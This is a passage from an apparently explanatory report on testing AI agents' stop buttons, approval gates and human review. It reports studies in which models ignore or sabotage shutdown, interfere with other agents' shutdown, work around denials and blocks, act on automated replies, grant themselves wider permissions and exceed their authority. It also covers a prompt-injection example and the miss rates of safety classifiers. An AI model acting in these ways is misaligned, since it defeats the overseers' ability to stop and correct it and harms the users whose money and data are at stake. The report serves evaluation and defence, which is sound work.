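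The signature check helped a lot. Without it, the non-compliance rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5% for Qwen and 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with zero when the check was available. But some models still carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. In 77% of the non-compliant responses from tests without the check, the model neither stopped nor openly refused or postponed, and usually just continued with the task. An evaluator who searches transcripts for refusals will therefore miss most of the failures.

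The researchers also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The agent was supposed to ignore these requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 such tests, while Qwen, the worst at obeying genuine requests, never stopped. Training a model to stop more readily may therefore make it easier for an outsider to stop it, unless the model can reliably check who is asking.

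All these figures concern models' replies to text. Biyani and colleagues blocked any further commands the models proposed, and when a model agreed to stop, its reply didn't shut down a running process. The results show why typing "stop" is unreliable, but they can't show whether any product's stop button works.

In other experiments, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a chance to interfere with the shutdown mechanism, running more than 100,000 trials. According to Perez, some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the study used a single task with no significant harm at stake, and argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That criticism seems right about how common the behaviour is, but evaluators also have to guard against rare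 behaviour, and for that purpose it is enough that some models sabotaged the mechanism repeatedly.

The newest results concern groups of agents. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a September 23, 2026 paper in which Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff tested whether one AI agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. Across 17 models, they found interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents and 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents were involved. Explicitly telling the agents not to interfere reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Earlier in 2026, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* reported similar behaviour in experiments at two University of California campuses.

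The gap between 38.3% and 8.4% is large, but neither figure can be used to predict how often a real product would fail. Both are averages over 17 models, measured in controlled environments and in situations that Knecht and her co-authors chose. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. The study still supports testing agents together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to do so, arguing mathematically that agents which would each accept being switched off may not accept it as a group.

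For the travel agent, this means pressing Stop on the main agent while its helpers are running, and on one helper while the main agent is running. It also means checking what the agents have permission to change. If an agent's account can edit the stop setting or restart a halted process, whether Stop works depends partly on the model's behaviour, even though the button is in code. The model's behaviour matters much less if the account lacks those permissions.

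### What machinery standards add

Engineers have been testing emergency stops on machines for much longer. The main international standard is ISO 13850, whose current edition dates from 2015. The previous edition (ISO, 2006) states that a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop. Many software stops would fail that rule. If the traveller has to open a menu, choose "Manage task", press Stop and confirm, the evaluator should count four actions and include the time they take. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, adds that the device must be available wherever someone may need it, which for Yue was on her phone.

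A second standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine. Category 0 removes the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. Software has rough equivalents. A category 0 stop would kill the agent's process and revoke its logins at once, category 1 would let the agent cancel unfinished requests before losing its logins, and category 2 would be a pause.

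A stop requirement should state which category the company intends, because the same test result can mean different things. A login that still works after the stop is a serious fault in category 1 but normal in category 2. *Stop Categories*, an engineering article that reproduces the IEC definitions, calls for a risk assessment before the category is chosen. The travel agent's requirement, which includes cancellation messages, describes a category 1 stop. That is sensible when the agent has picked the wrong hotel. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, it should not have five more seconds to send messages, so the company needs a category 0 stop as well.

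Safety engineers also repeat their tests, because an emergency stop may sit unused for months and break without anyone noticing. These periodic checks for hidden faults are called proof tests. If faults appear at a rate of λ per year and the tests are T years apart, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so the stop is out of order about λT/2 of the time. Suppose software updates break the travel agent's Stop button once a year. With monthly tests, the button is broken about 4% of the time (1 × 1/12 ÷ 2), compared with about 0.14% with daily automated tests. This approximation assumes that every test finds the fault and that the company repairs it immediately.

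Software usually breaks because somebody changed something, so the travel company should repeat the stop test whenever it updates the app, adds a tool or changes the model. Tests on a regular schedule are also useful because the hotel's booking system can change without the travel company knowing.

Stopping an agent is unlike stopping a saw when the agent's work has already left the system. A saw can't cut anyone once its power is off and the blade has stopped, but stopping an agent doesn't make a payment safe in the same way. If the harness stops after sending €240 but before receiving the receipt, the money may be gone and the software may have no record of it. A chemical plant is a closer comparison. Perez explains that an abrupt halt there can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

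Machinery engineers accept that a stop can't remove every danger. Motor Control Warehouse describes the emergency stop as a backup to the main safety measures, and ISO (2015) exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Similarly, a traveller who presses Stop a second after an instant bank transfer goes through is too late to prevent it. The company could hold each order for thirty seconds before sending it, so that the user has time to press Stop. Otherwise, the only user control that can prevent the wrong payment is one that makes the agent ask before paying.

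## How is an approval gate tested?

An AI travel agent can ask for approval before paying and still spend money its user never agreed to spend. It might describe one room and book another, or treat silence as a yes. Evaluators therefore check separately whether the agent asks whenever it should, whether its request describes the action accurately, whether the action that runs is the one the user approved, and whether the action stays blocked if the user refuses or doesn't answer.

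The evaluator can reuse the test hotel, bank and mailbox from the stop tests, but also needs a program that plays the traveller. This program records each prompt, waits for a set time, and then clicks Allow, clicks Refuse or does nothing.

### Does the agent ask?

The evaluator gives the agent tasks that should end in a purchase and has the program allow each one. The evaluator then goes through the charges in the bank's log and checks that a prompt came before each one. Starting from the prompts would miss any purchase made without one. Runs in which the agent never reached a payment count as neither passes nor failures.

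The tasks should lead to payment by different routes, such as a payment tool, a hotel's website, a paid upgrade to an existing ticket, and an email asking a clerk to charge the card on file. If code enforces the gate, a script can replace the model and try every route. If a model judges when approval is needed, each route needs many runs. Some tasks, such as comparing prices, should require no approval, to show how often the agent asks needlessly. Security researchers have reported flaws in released agents that let actions bypass the approval prompt, so the evaluator should check that the tested version includes the fixes.

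Other tasks should contain an instruction that sounds like permission. In one example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a user tells the agent to delete all emails under a certain label, and the agent selects them but still asks before deleting them. A different agent might treat the original request as approval. Some users would prefer that, but the travel company promised to ask before every purchase, so an agent told to "book the cheapest one" still fails the test if it buys without asking.

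### Is the prompt true?

Before the test, the evaluator lists the facts that an approval prompt must show. For a hotel booking, these might be the name, dates, total price, cancellation terms and any repeat charges. The evaluator then compares each prompt with the request that the harness is holding.

The test hotel should make it difficult to write an accurate and complete approval prompt. It might advertise a room at €240 and add €30 in tourist tax on the last page, or describe a non-refundable room as "flexible" in large type. The evaluator should count a false price, such as €240, separately from an omission, such as when the prompt gives the price as €270 but leaves out the cancellation terms. The company can fix the omission by adding a line to the prompt's template, but a false price means that the agent or the harness has the price wrong.

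An approval prompt can be true and still leave out something important. Operator's question about the emails refers to "all the emails in the GitHub Notifications label" but doesn't include how many there are. The user can look at the inbox on the screen, but someone who reads only the question can't tell whether they are about to lose two emails or two thousand.

### Does the approved action run?

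In one test of an approval gate, the evaluator changes a detail of a hotel booking while the approval prompt is open. For example, the price rises from €240 to €290 before the test program clicks Allow. The agent passes if it asks again or drops the booking, and fails if it pays €290. Other runs change the dates or the room.

The evaluator also opens two prompts at once, one for a hotel and one for a flight, and allows only the flight. This would catch the fault Joshi describes, in which a harness applies the user's click to the wrong request. In another run, the hotel accepts the booking but its reply never arrives, so the harness gets an error. The agent fails the test if it tries again and the hotel records two bookings.

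### Refusal and silence

After the program clicks Refuse, the evaluator keeps watching, because the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. The agent fails if it books the refused room through a different website, but it may suggest a cheaper hotel and ask again.

OpenAI has tested whether its coding agent, Codex, tries to get around denials from Auto-review, a feature in which a second model checks certain commands. If the second model denies a command, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which each run began just after a denial. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. GPT-6 Astra never did. On an updated version of the test, Sol's rate was 7.3%.

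Models complied much less often when they were blocked by an access error or a content restriction in the software they were using. Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that it had turned off safeguards that might have stopped the workarounds. None of the blocks came from a person, and models might treat a user's refusal differently. The results still give evaluators good reason to continue a test after the user refuses approval, to see whether the model looks for a workaround.

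The travel agent's requirement counts fifteen minutes of silence as a refusal. To test this, the program leaves a prompt open for fifteen minutes, then clicks Allow a minute later. The late click should produce a new prompt or nothing. In other runs, the program closes the app or sends an automatic reply, such as an out-of-office message.

Approval gates are worth testing with automatic replies, because a model may go ahead after receiving one, even though no person has approved the action. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), according to OpenAI. In some of those cases, the model's written reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

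### What "always allow" allows

The program clicks "always allow" on a €40 airport transfer. A script then requests purchases that are less and less like the first:

- the same transfer again;
- a €400 limousine from the same company;
- a transfer from another company;
- a hotel room.

The evaluator notes which requests go through without a prompt and compares them with the wording beside the button. If the wording was "Always allow purchases from this company", the permission covers a limousine from that company, though this would surprise many travellers, but not a hotel room from another company. The evaluator repeats the requests in a new conversation, after a restart and through a helper agent, then withdraws the permission and checks that the prompts return.

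An agent should also need approval to change its own approval settings. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, one user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes. Without asking, Astra let the helper take every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and scheduled it. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the tasks (0.063%) as this severe or worse.

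An agent can also wrongly carry permission over from one task to the next. OpenAI tested this on dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, by giving them a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user announcing it. The agents went moderately beyond their authority in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten tasks in between. OpenAI found no severe breaches.

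In a separate test with changes partway through a task, the dots passed all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. By the formula used for stop buttons, 17 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

### Gate recall and needless prompts

The first test produces two rates. In a hypothetical example, the travel agent takes 400 actions, 100 of which need approval.

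| | Agent asked | Agent didn't ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action needed approval | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Action didn't need approval | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Gate recall is the share of actions needing approval where the agent asked for it, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The needless prompt rate is the share of other actions where the agent asked for approval, here 30 out of 300, or 10%.

An evaluator needs to measure both recall and the needless prompt rate, because an agent can get perfect recall by asking before every click. Its needless prompt rate would then be 100%, and its users would soon stop reading the prompts. Even a 10% rate can make most prompts needless, because most of an agent's actions are harmless. If planning a trip takes 98 harmless actions and two purchases, the traveller can expect about ten needless prompts and two useful ones.

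The chance of a miss also grows with the number of purchases. With 95% recall, the chance that at least one of ten purchases goes through without a prompt is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| Gate recall | 10 purchases | 50 purchases | 100 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The agent would need recall of about 99.95% to keep the chance of it making any purchase without asking below 5% over 100 purchases. That is a strong reason to put the gate in code if the harness can recognise a purchase.

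The table assumes that misses are independent, which they may not be. An agent might ask for approval everywhere except on one airline's website, leaving only the customers who use that site without a gate. Evaluators should therefore report recall separately for each route to payment. A missed prompt doesn't always cause harm, since the agent may have chosen the room the traveller wanted.

### Who decides what needs approval?

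The developer of a consumer product usually decides first which actions need approval. To write Operator's policy, OpenAI rated tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. It required safeguards such as confirmation for making purchases, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Operator was supposed to refuse some tasks, including buying stocks. Evaluators should count refusals separately, because an agent that refuses a task never reaches the approval step.

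The model is then trained to follow the policy. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, it trained that model on examples of when to ask the user for confirmation and when to refuse. Software may enforce some of the same limits, but the model determines when to ask for confirmation.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model follows OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can now customise for their own products. A score measured under OpenAI's default policy doesn't show how often the same model asks for confirmation in a product with a different policy.

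Even with a written policy, the people who label the test actions will disagree. One labeller may think that accepting an airline's terms needs approval, while another thinks it's part of buying the ticket. Suppose three people label the same actions. All three say that 80 actions need approval, and the agent asks before 78 of them. Two of the three say that another 12 need approval, and the agent asks before four of those. Only one person says that another eight need approval, and the agent asks before one of those.

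| Approval needed if | Actions | Agent asked | Gate recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labellers agree | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| At least two agree | 92 | 82 | 89.1% |
| At least one thinks so | 100 | 83 | 83.0% |

A developer could publish 97.5% and a critic 83%, and both could be right, depending on how they settled disagreements between labellers. The report should therefore state the rule it used and ideally give the score under more than one rule. The labellers should finish before they see what the agent did. Otherwise, they may decide that an action was harmless because the agent didn't ask for approval.

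Users don't all want the same prompts. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share in various situations. A model trained to predict their decisions was right 66.9% of the time when it knew nothing about a person's earlier choices, and 85.1% overall. Knowing a few earlier choices improved its predictions a lot, so people seem fairly consistent even where they differ from each other. The study covers sharing data such as passport numbers, and preferences about purchases may differ. Participants also often gave too much or too little permission, so their answers are an imperfect standard.

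### What OpenAI measured in 2025

Before adding any safeguards to Operator, OpenAI gave it 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 mistakes. Eight were fixable within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

OpenAI then tested whether the finished agent asked for confirmation, using 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Average recall was 92%. If each category counts equally, an agent could score 92% without ever asking in one category, provided it asked 96.8% of the time in the other 19.

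OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but does not explain how it calculated that figure. If mistakes are equally likely whether or not the agent asks for confirmation, an agent that asks 92% of the time gives its user a chance to catch 92% of them. To cut the risk by 90%, users would then have to catch nearly every mistake they are shown. The recall test could not measure whether people read the prompts.

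OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports similar results from six months later. The new agent's recall was 91.0%, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. Its recall was higher on the most serious actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changing who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because the agent had behaved correctly in many of the apparent failures. That may well be true, but without a corrected figure, outsiders can't tell how much better the agent did. Neither card reports the rate of needless prompts alongside recall.

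### What developers have published in 2026

In the GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, OpenAI compares seven models on user confirmations:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
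| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The general score barely changed across these models, although they became much more capable in other ways. It is also close to the 2025 scores of 91% to 92%, but OpenAI may have changed the tasks since then. The card doesn't define the score. If it is recall, as in the earlier cards, Sol's 0.98 for financial transactions means about an 18% chance of making at least one of ten payments without asking the user first. For general confirmations, the chance of at least one miss in ten actions is about 52%.

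OpenAI doesn't report the number of tasks behind these scores, or how often the models asked for confirmation when they didn't need to. Without the number of tasks, we can't tell whether Sol is worse at asking about payments than GPT-5.5. On 100 tasks, the difference would be two missed prompts and could easily be chance. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, however, lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours OpenAI tests for.

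In its September 2026 tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measured what happens when an agent doesn't ask for approval. It gave models tasks in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without the written policy that tells the model when to get approval.

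| Share of bad outcomes | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a lot, especially with transactions. It helped Astra only a little, though Astra made fewer mistakes to begin with. Astra's rate of exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) didn't improve, and it still made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 4.3% with the policy in place. The tests were deliberately hard, so customers should see a lower rate, but the result shows that instructing a model to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will.

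These outcome rates can't be converted into gate recall, because a bad outcome might mean that the agent never asked, asked about the wrong thing, or leaked data while doing something that didn't seem to need approval. But the outcome matters more to a customer than the number of prompts, and comparing outcomes with and without the policy is a better test of whether asking helps than any recall score.

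Other developers' published tests often measure different things. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* uses benchmarks such as Online Mind2Web and WebVoyager, which test whether an agent can complete tasks on websites. An agent could do well on them without ever asking permission. Anthropic has published error rates for software that decides when to involve the user.

### When software approves in the user's place

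Before auto mode, users tired of clicking "approve" could avoid Claude Code's prompts in two ways, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that takes work to set up, or turn off permission checks entirely, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

Auto mode is meant to fall between the two. A classifier model checks the agent's tool calls and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode became the default on four subscription plans in August 2026.

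The *2025 AI Agent Index* entry for Claude Code, which lists the actions that need permission, therefore no longer describes what those subscribers see when they start. They can now expect the software to let ordinary commands through and stop dangerous ones, so an evaluator has to test how well the classifier distinguishes between the two.

gu-log (2026), a blog, summarises Anthropic's own tests of the classifier. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test, which used 128 scenarios. A miss is an action that the classifier should have blocked and didn't, and a false alarm is a block on an acceptable action.

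| Test | Actions | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real traffic | 10,000 | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real cases of an agent overstepping | 52 | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic: synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | not measured |
| Separate stress test | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. According to gu-log, the first stage alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of real traffic and missed 6.6% of overstepping cases, while the full system raised false alarms on 0.4% and missed 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed actions in return for far fewer interruptions. That may be sensible for a programmer who can restore files from a backup, but it would be a bad trade for an AI travel agent that makes bank transfers.

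The 17% is also imprecise. It comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The stress test found far more misses, 115 out of 142 actions that the classifier should have blocked. Its scenarios varied how much an action could affect and how risky the surroundings were, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from real use, so the two rates can both be correct. Another Claude model judged which actions were excessive, with people checking its work, and a different judge might have classified some actions differently. Even so, 17% is not a reliable estimate of the miss rate for unfamiliar work. The miss rate could also depend on settings, since users can edit the block rules, the exceptions and the list of places the classifier treats as their own.

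*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026. A separate reviewer agent approves or denies actions that would reach outside the sandbox. Codex then stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it sees. That rate may be right if nearly all requests are harmless, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would have an even higher one.

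To measure the reviewer's accuracy, OpenAI took records of dots working for its employees and had GPT-6 Astra edit them so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence giving the user's permission. OpenAI made 30 cases in each of six categories, including financial commitments and destructive actions, and checked how many the reviewer rejected. It reports generally good recall, with slightly weaker results when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. With 30 cases in a category, each miss lowers that category's score by more than three percentage points.

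OpenAI also replayed 5,000 unedited employee requests to see how many the reviewer denied. That denial rate is only a rough guide to false alarms, because some of the requests may have deserved a denial. Employees' requests may also differ from customers' requests.

An evaluator should also check which actions never reach the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, and if the approval policy is set to "never", there is nothing to review. A test that counts only the reviewer's decisions would miss these actions, so the evaluator has to start from a log of everything the agent did.

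## Do people using the controls catch what they should?

Even when an approval gate pauses for approval before every purchase and shows an accurate description of it, a traveller can still click Allow on the wrong hotel. Evaluators can test the gate with scripts, but they need to test with people to find out how often users approve bad requests.

### Why people approve bad requests

The best-known reason people miss problems they should catch is habit. People who have clicked "approve" very often can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people under pressure to deliver may also approve just to keep the work moving, so a vendor can't assume that a long run of approvals shows growing trust.

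Other people read the prompt and still can't judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave too little information. One prompt showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The prompt would pass an accuracy test, since that is exactly the command that will run.

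Sometimes the warning sign appears several steps before the approval request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved that recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt looks wrong.

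A person may also supervise too many agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Suppose one employee approves requests from 20 copies of the travel agent, each planning one trip an hour with about twelve prompts. The employee would receive about 240 prompts an hour, or one every 15 seconds. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people spent a median of 16 seconds on a short prompt and 33 seconds on the most informative one. At that pace, an hour's prompts would take the employee more than an hour to review, even if they were all short.

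In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent live avoided more of the manipulative designs on websites but noticed fewer of them, as their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen.

### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee software agents (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). The developers rarely watched an agent work. Most gave it small tasks and waited for the result, and a few took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

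The developers did most of their checking after the agent had done the work, and they shortened it in four ways. They assumed the agent had followed the plan they agreed with it, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's work. They also trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

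The people interviewed weren't careless. One read and approved every line of code in serious projects, and several relaxed their checks only for prototypes. Of the 17, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and most were at well-resourced technology firms, so the interviews can't show how common each shortcut is. Evaluators can still use them to decide where to hide a test error, such as in a step that departs from the agreed plan.

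Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested something close to the second shortcut. They gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the checks. They felt confident even so, sometimes after running generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. A log showing many clicks and test runs is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the part that mattered.

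### What the usage data show

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on how people supervise Claude Code. In the first, from February 2026, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, according to The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study. Experienced users also used automatic approval more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent run and stepping in when something seems unusual.

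That would be a sensible way to supervise. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Some of the shift may just come from people changing a default setting that required them to approve every action. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

The second set, from August 2026, covers approvals. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier, but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

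Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be right. The rejected plans suggest that the same users can be critical when a decision seems worth their time. But as with Codex's automated reviewer, a high approval rate may only mean that nearly all the requests are harmless. Evaluators need to include bad requests in their tests to find out whether people would catch them.

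### The seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, the evaluator mixes known bad requests with sound ones and counts how many of the bad ones the reviewer rejects. For the travel agent, an evaluator could ask customers to plan trips with the ordinary app, connected to the test bank and test hotel. A script would then replace some of the purchase requests with bad ones, such as a hotel on the wrong dates, a non-refundable room for someone who asked for a flexible one, or a payment to an unknown company.

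The evaluator decides beforehand which requests are bad and why. Some sound requests should also look odd, such as by involving an unfamiliar airline. Otherwise, reviewers could score well by rejecting anything unusual. Approving a planted bad request must do no harm. In its own test, Anthropic changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

People look more carefully when they know someone is testing their vigilance. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes a test platform that avoids this by giving people realistic tasks without telling them that the tasks are a security test. Participants can agree to a study of the app in general and learn the study's exact purpose afterwards.

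Suppose the travellers see 400 requests, 40 of them seeded errors:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Sound requests | 18 | 342 | 360 |

The hit rate is the share of errors that reviewers reject, here 26 out of 40, or 65%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound requests they reject, here 18 out of 360, or 5%. With only 40 errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%. The range is wider if a few careless people account for most of the misses.

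Companies can also measure the override rate and the time per decision without seeding any errors, but both are easy to misread. The override rate is the share of all requests that people reject, which here is 44 out of 400, or 11%. A reviewer who rejected 11% of requests at random would have the same override rate but catch only four or five of the 40 errors. Time per decision can show that a reviewer didn't read a page of booking terms, if they decided in two seconds, but taking a minute doesn't prove that they read it.

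### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer can raise the hit rate, the share of bad requests caught, just by rejecting more requests. Signal detection theory separates how well reviewers distinguish between good and bad requests from how willing they are to reject any request.

The theory assumes that every request makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Bad requests raise more suspicion on average, but some look innocent, and some good requests look strange. The reviewer rejects every request that raises suspicion above a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad requests but also blocks more good ones.

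Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the travellers, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.0. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. If the travellers became more cautious and rejected 15% of sound requests instead of 5%, they would catch about 84% of the errors with no gain in skill.

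Hossain and colleagues measured both rates for four kinds of prompt. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer saw only one kind of prompt and judged twelve requests, half of them bad. The d′ values below follow from the pooled counts.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
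| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

In the invoice example, the last prompt would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reader would have to decide whether that broke the rules.

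People became more cautious as the prompts improved, but caution explains less than half of the gain. If the group with the short description had been cautious enough to reject 14.2% of sound requests, its hit rate would have risen from 45% to about 57%. The group with the last prompt reached 76%.

Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging it better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests with the arranged version than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The arrangement also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 bad requests. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

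### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Half of the requests in that experiment were bad. Real users may go for weeks without seeing one. Two other experiments from 2026 used smaller shares:

| Experiment | Bad requests | Bad requests rejected | Sound requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | 5.9% |
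| Anthropic | 1 in a session | 13.6% | not reported |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for. One group of 34 had to decide whether to approve each action, and spent about eight seconds on each. They approved 40% of the actions that went too far.

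Not all of those approvals were real mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. But 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and another 12 let it read private messages.

Another group first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and mostly chose "ask". They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared, and Yan added some participants to this group later without randomising. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people will read prompts more carefully just because there are fewer. Participants reported feeling in control under every design, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

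In the largest test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

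Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less about damage than real users would. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so readers can't calculate their d′. If the rate was 3%, the rate at which real users reject prompts, d′ would be about 0.8. Even so, the testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands that were meant to be obvious, so real users could do much better and still do badly.

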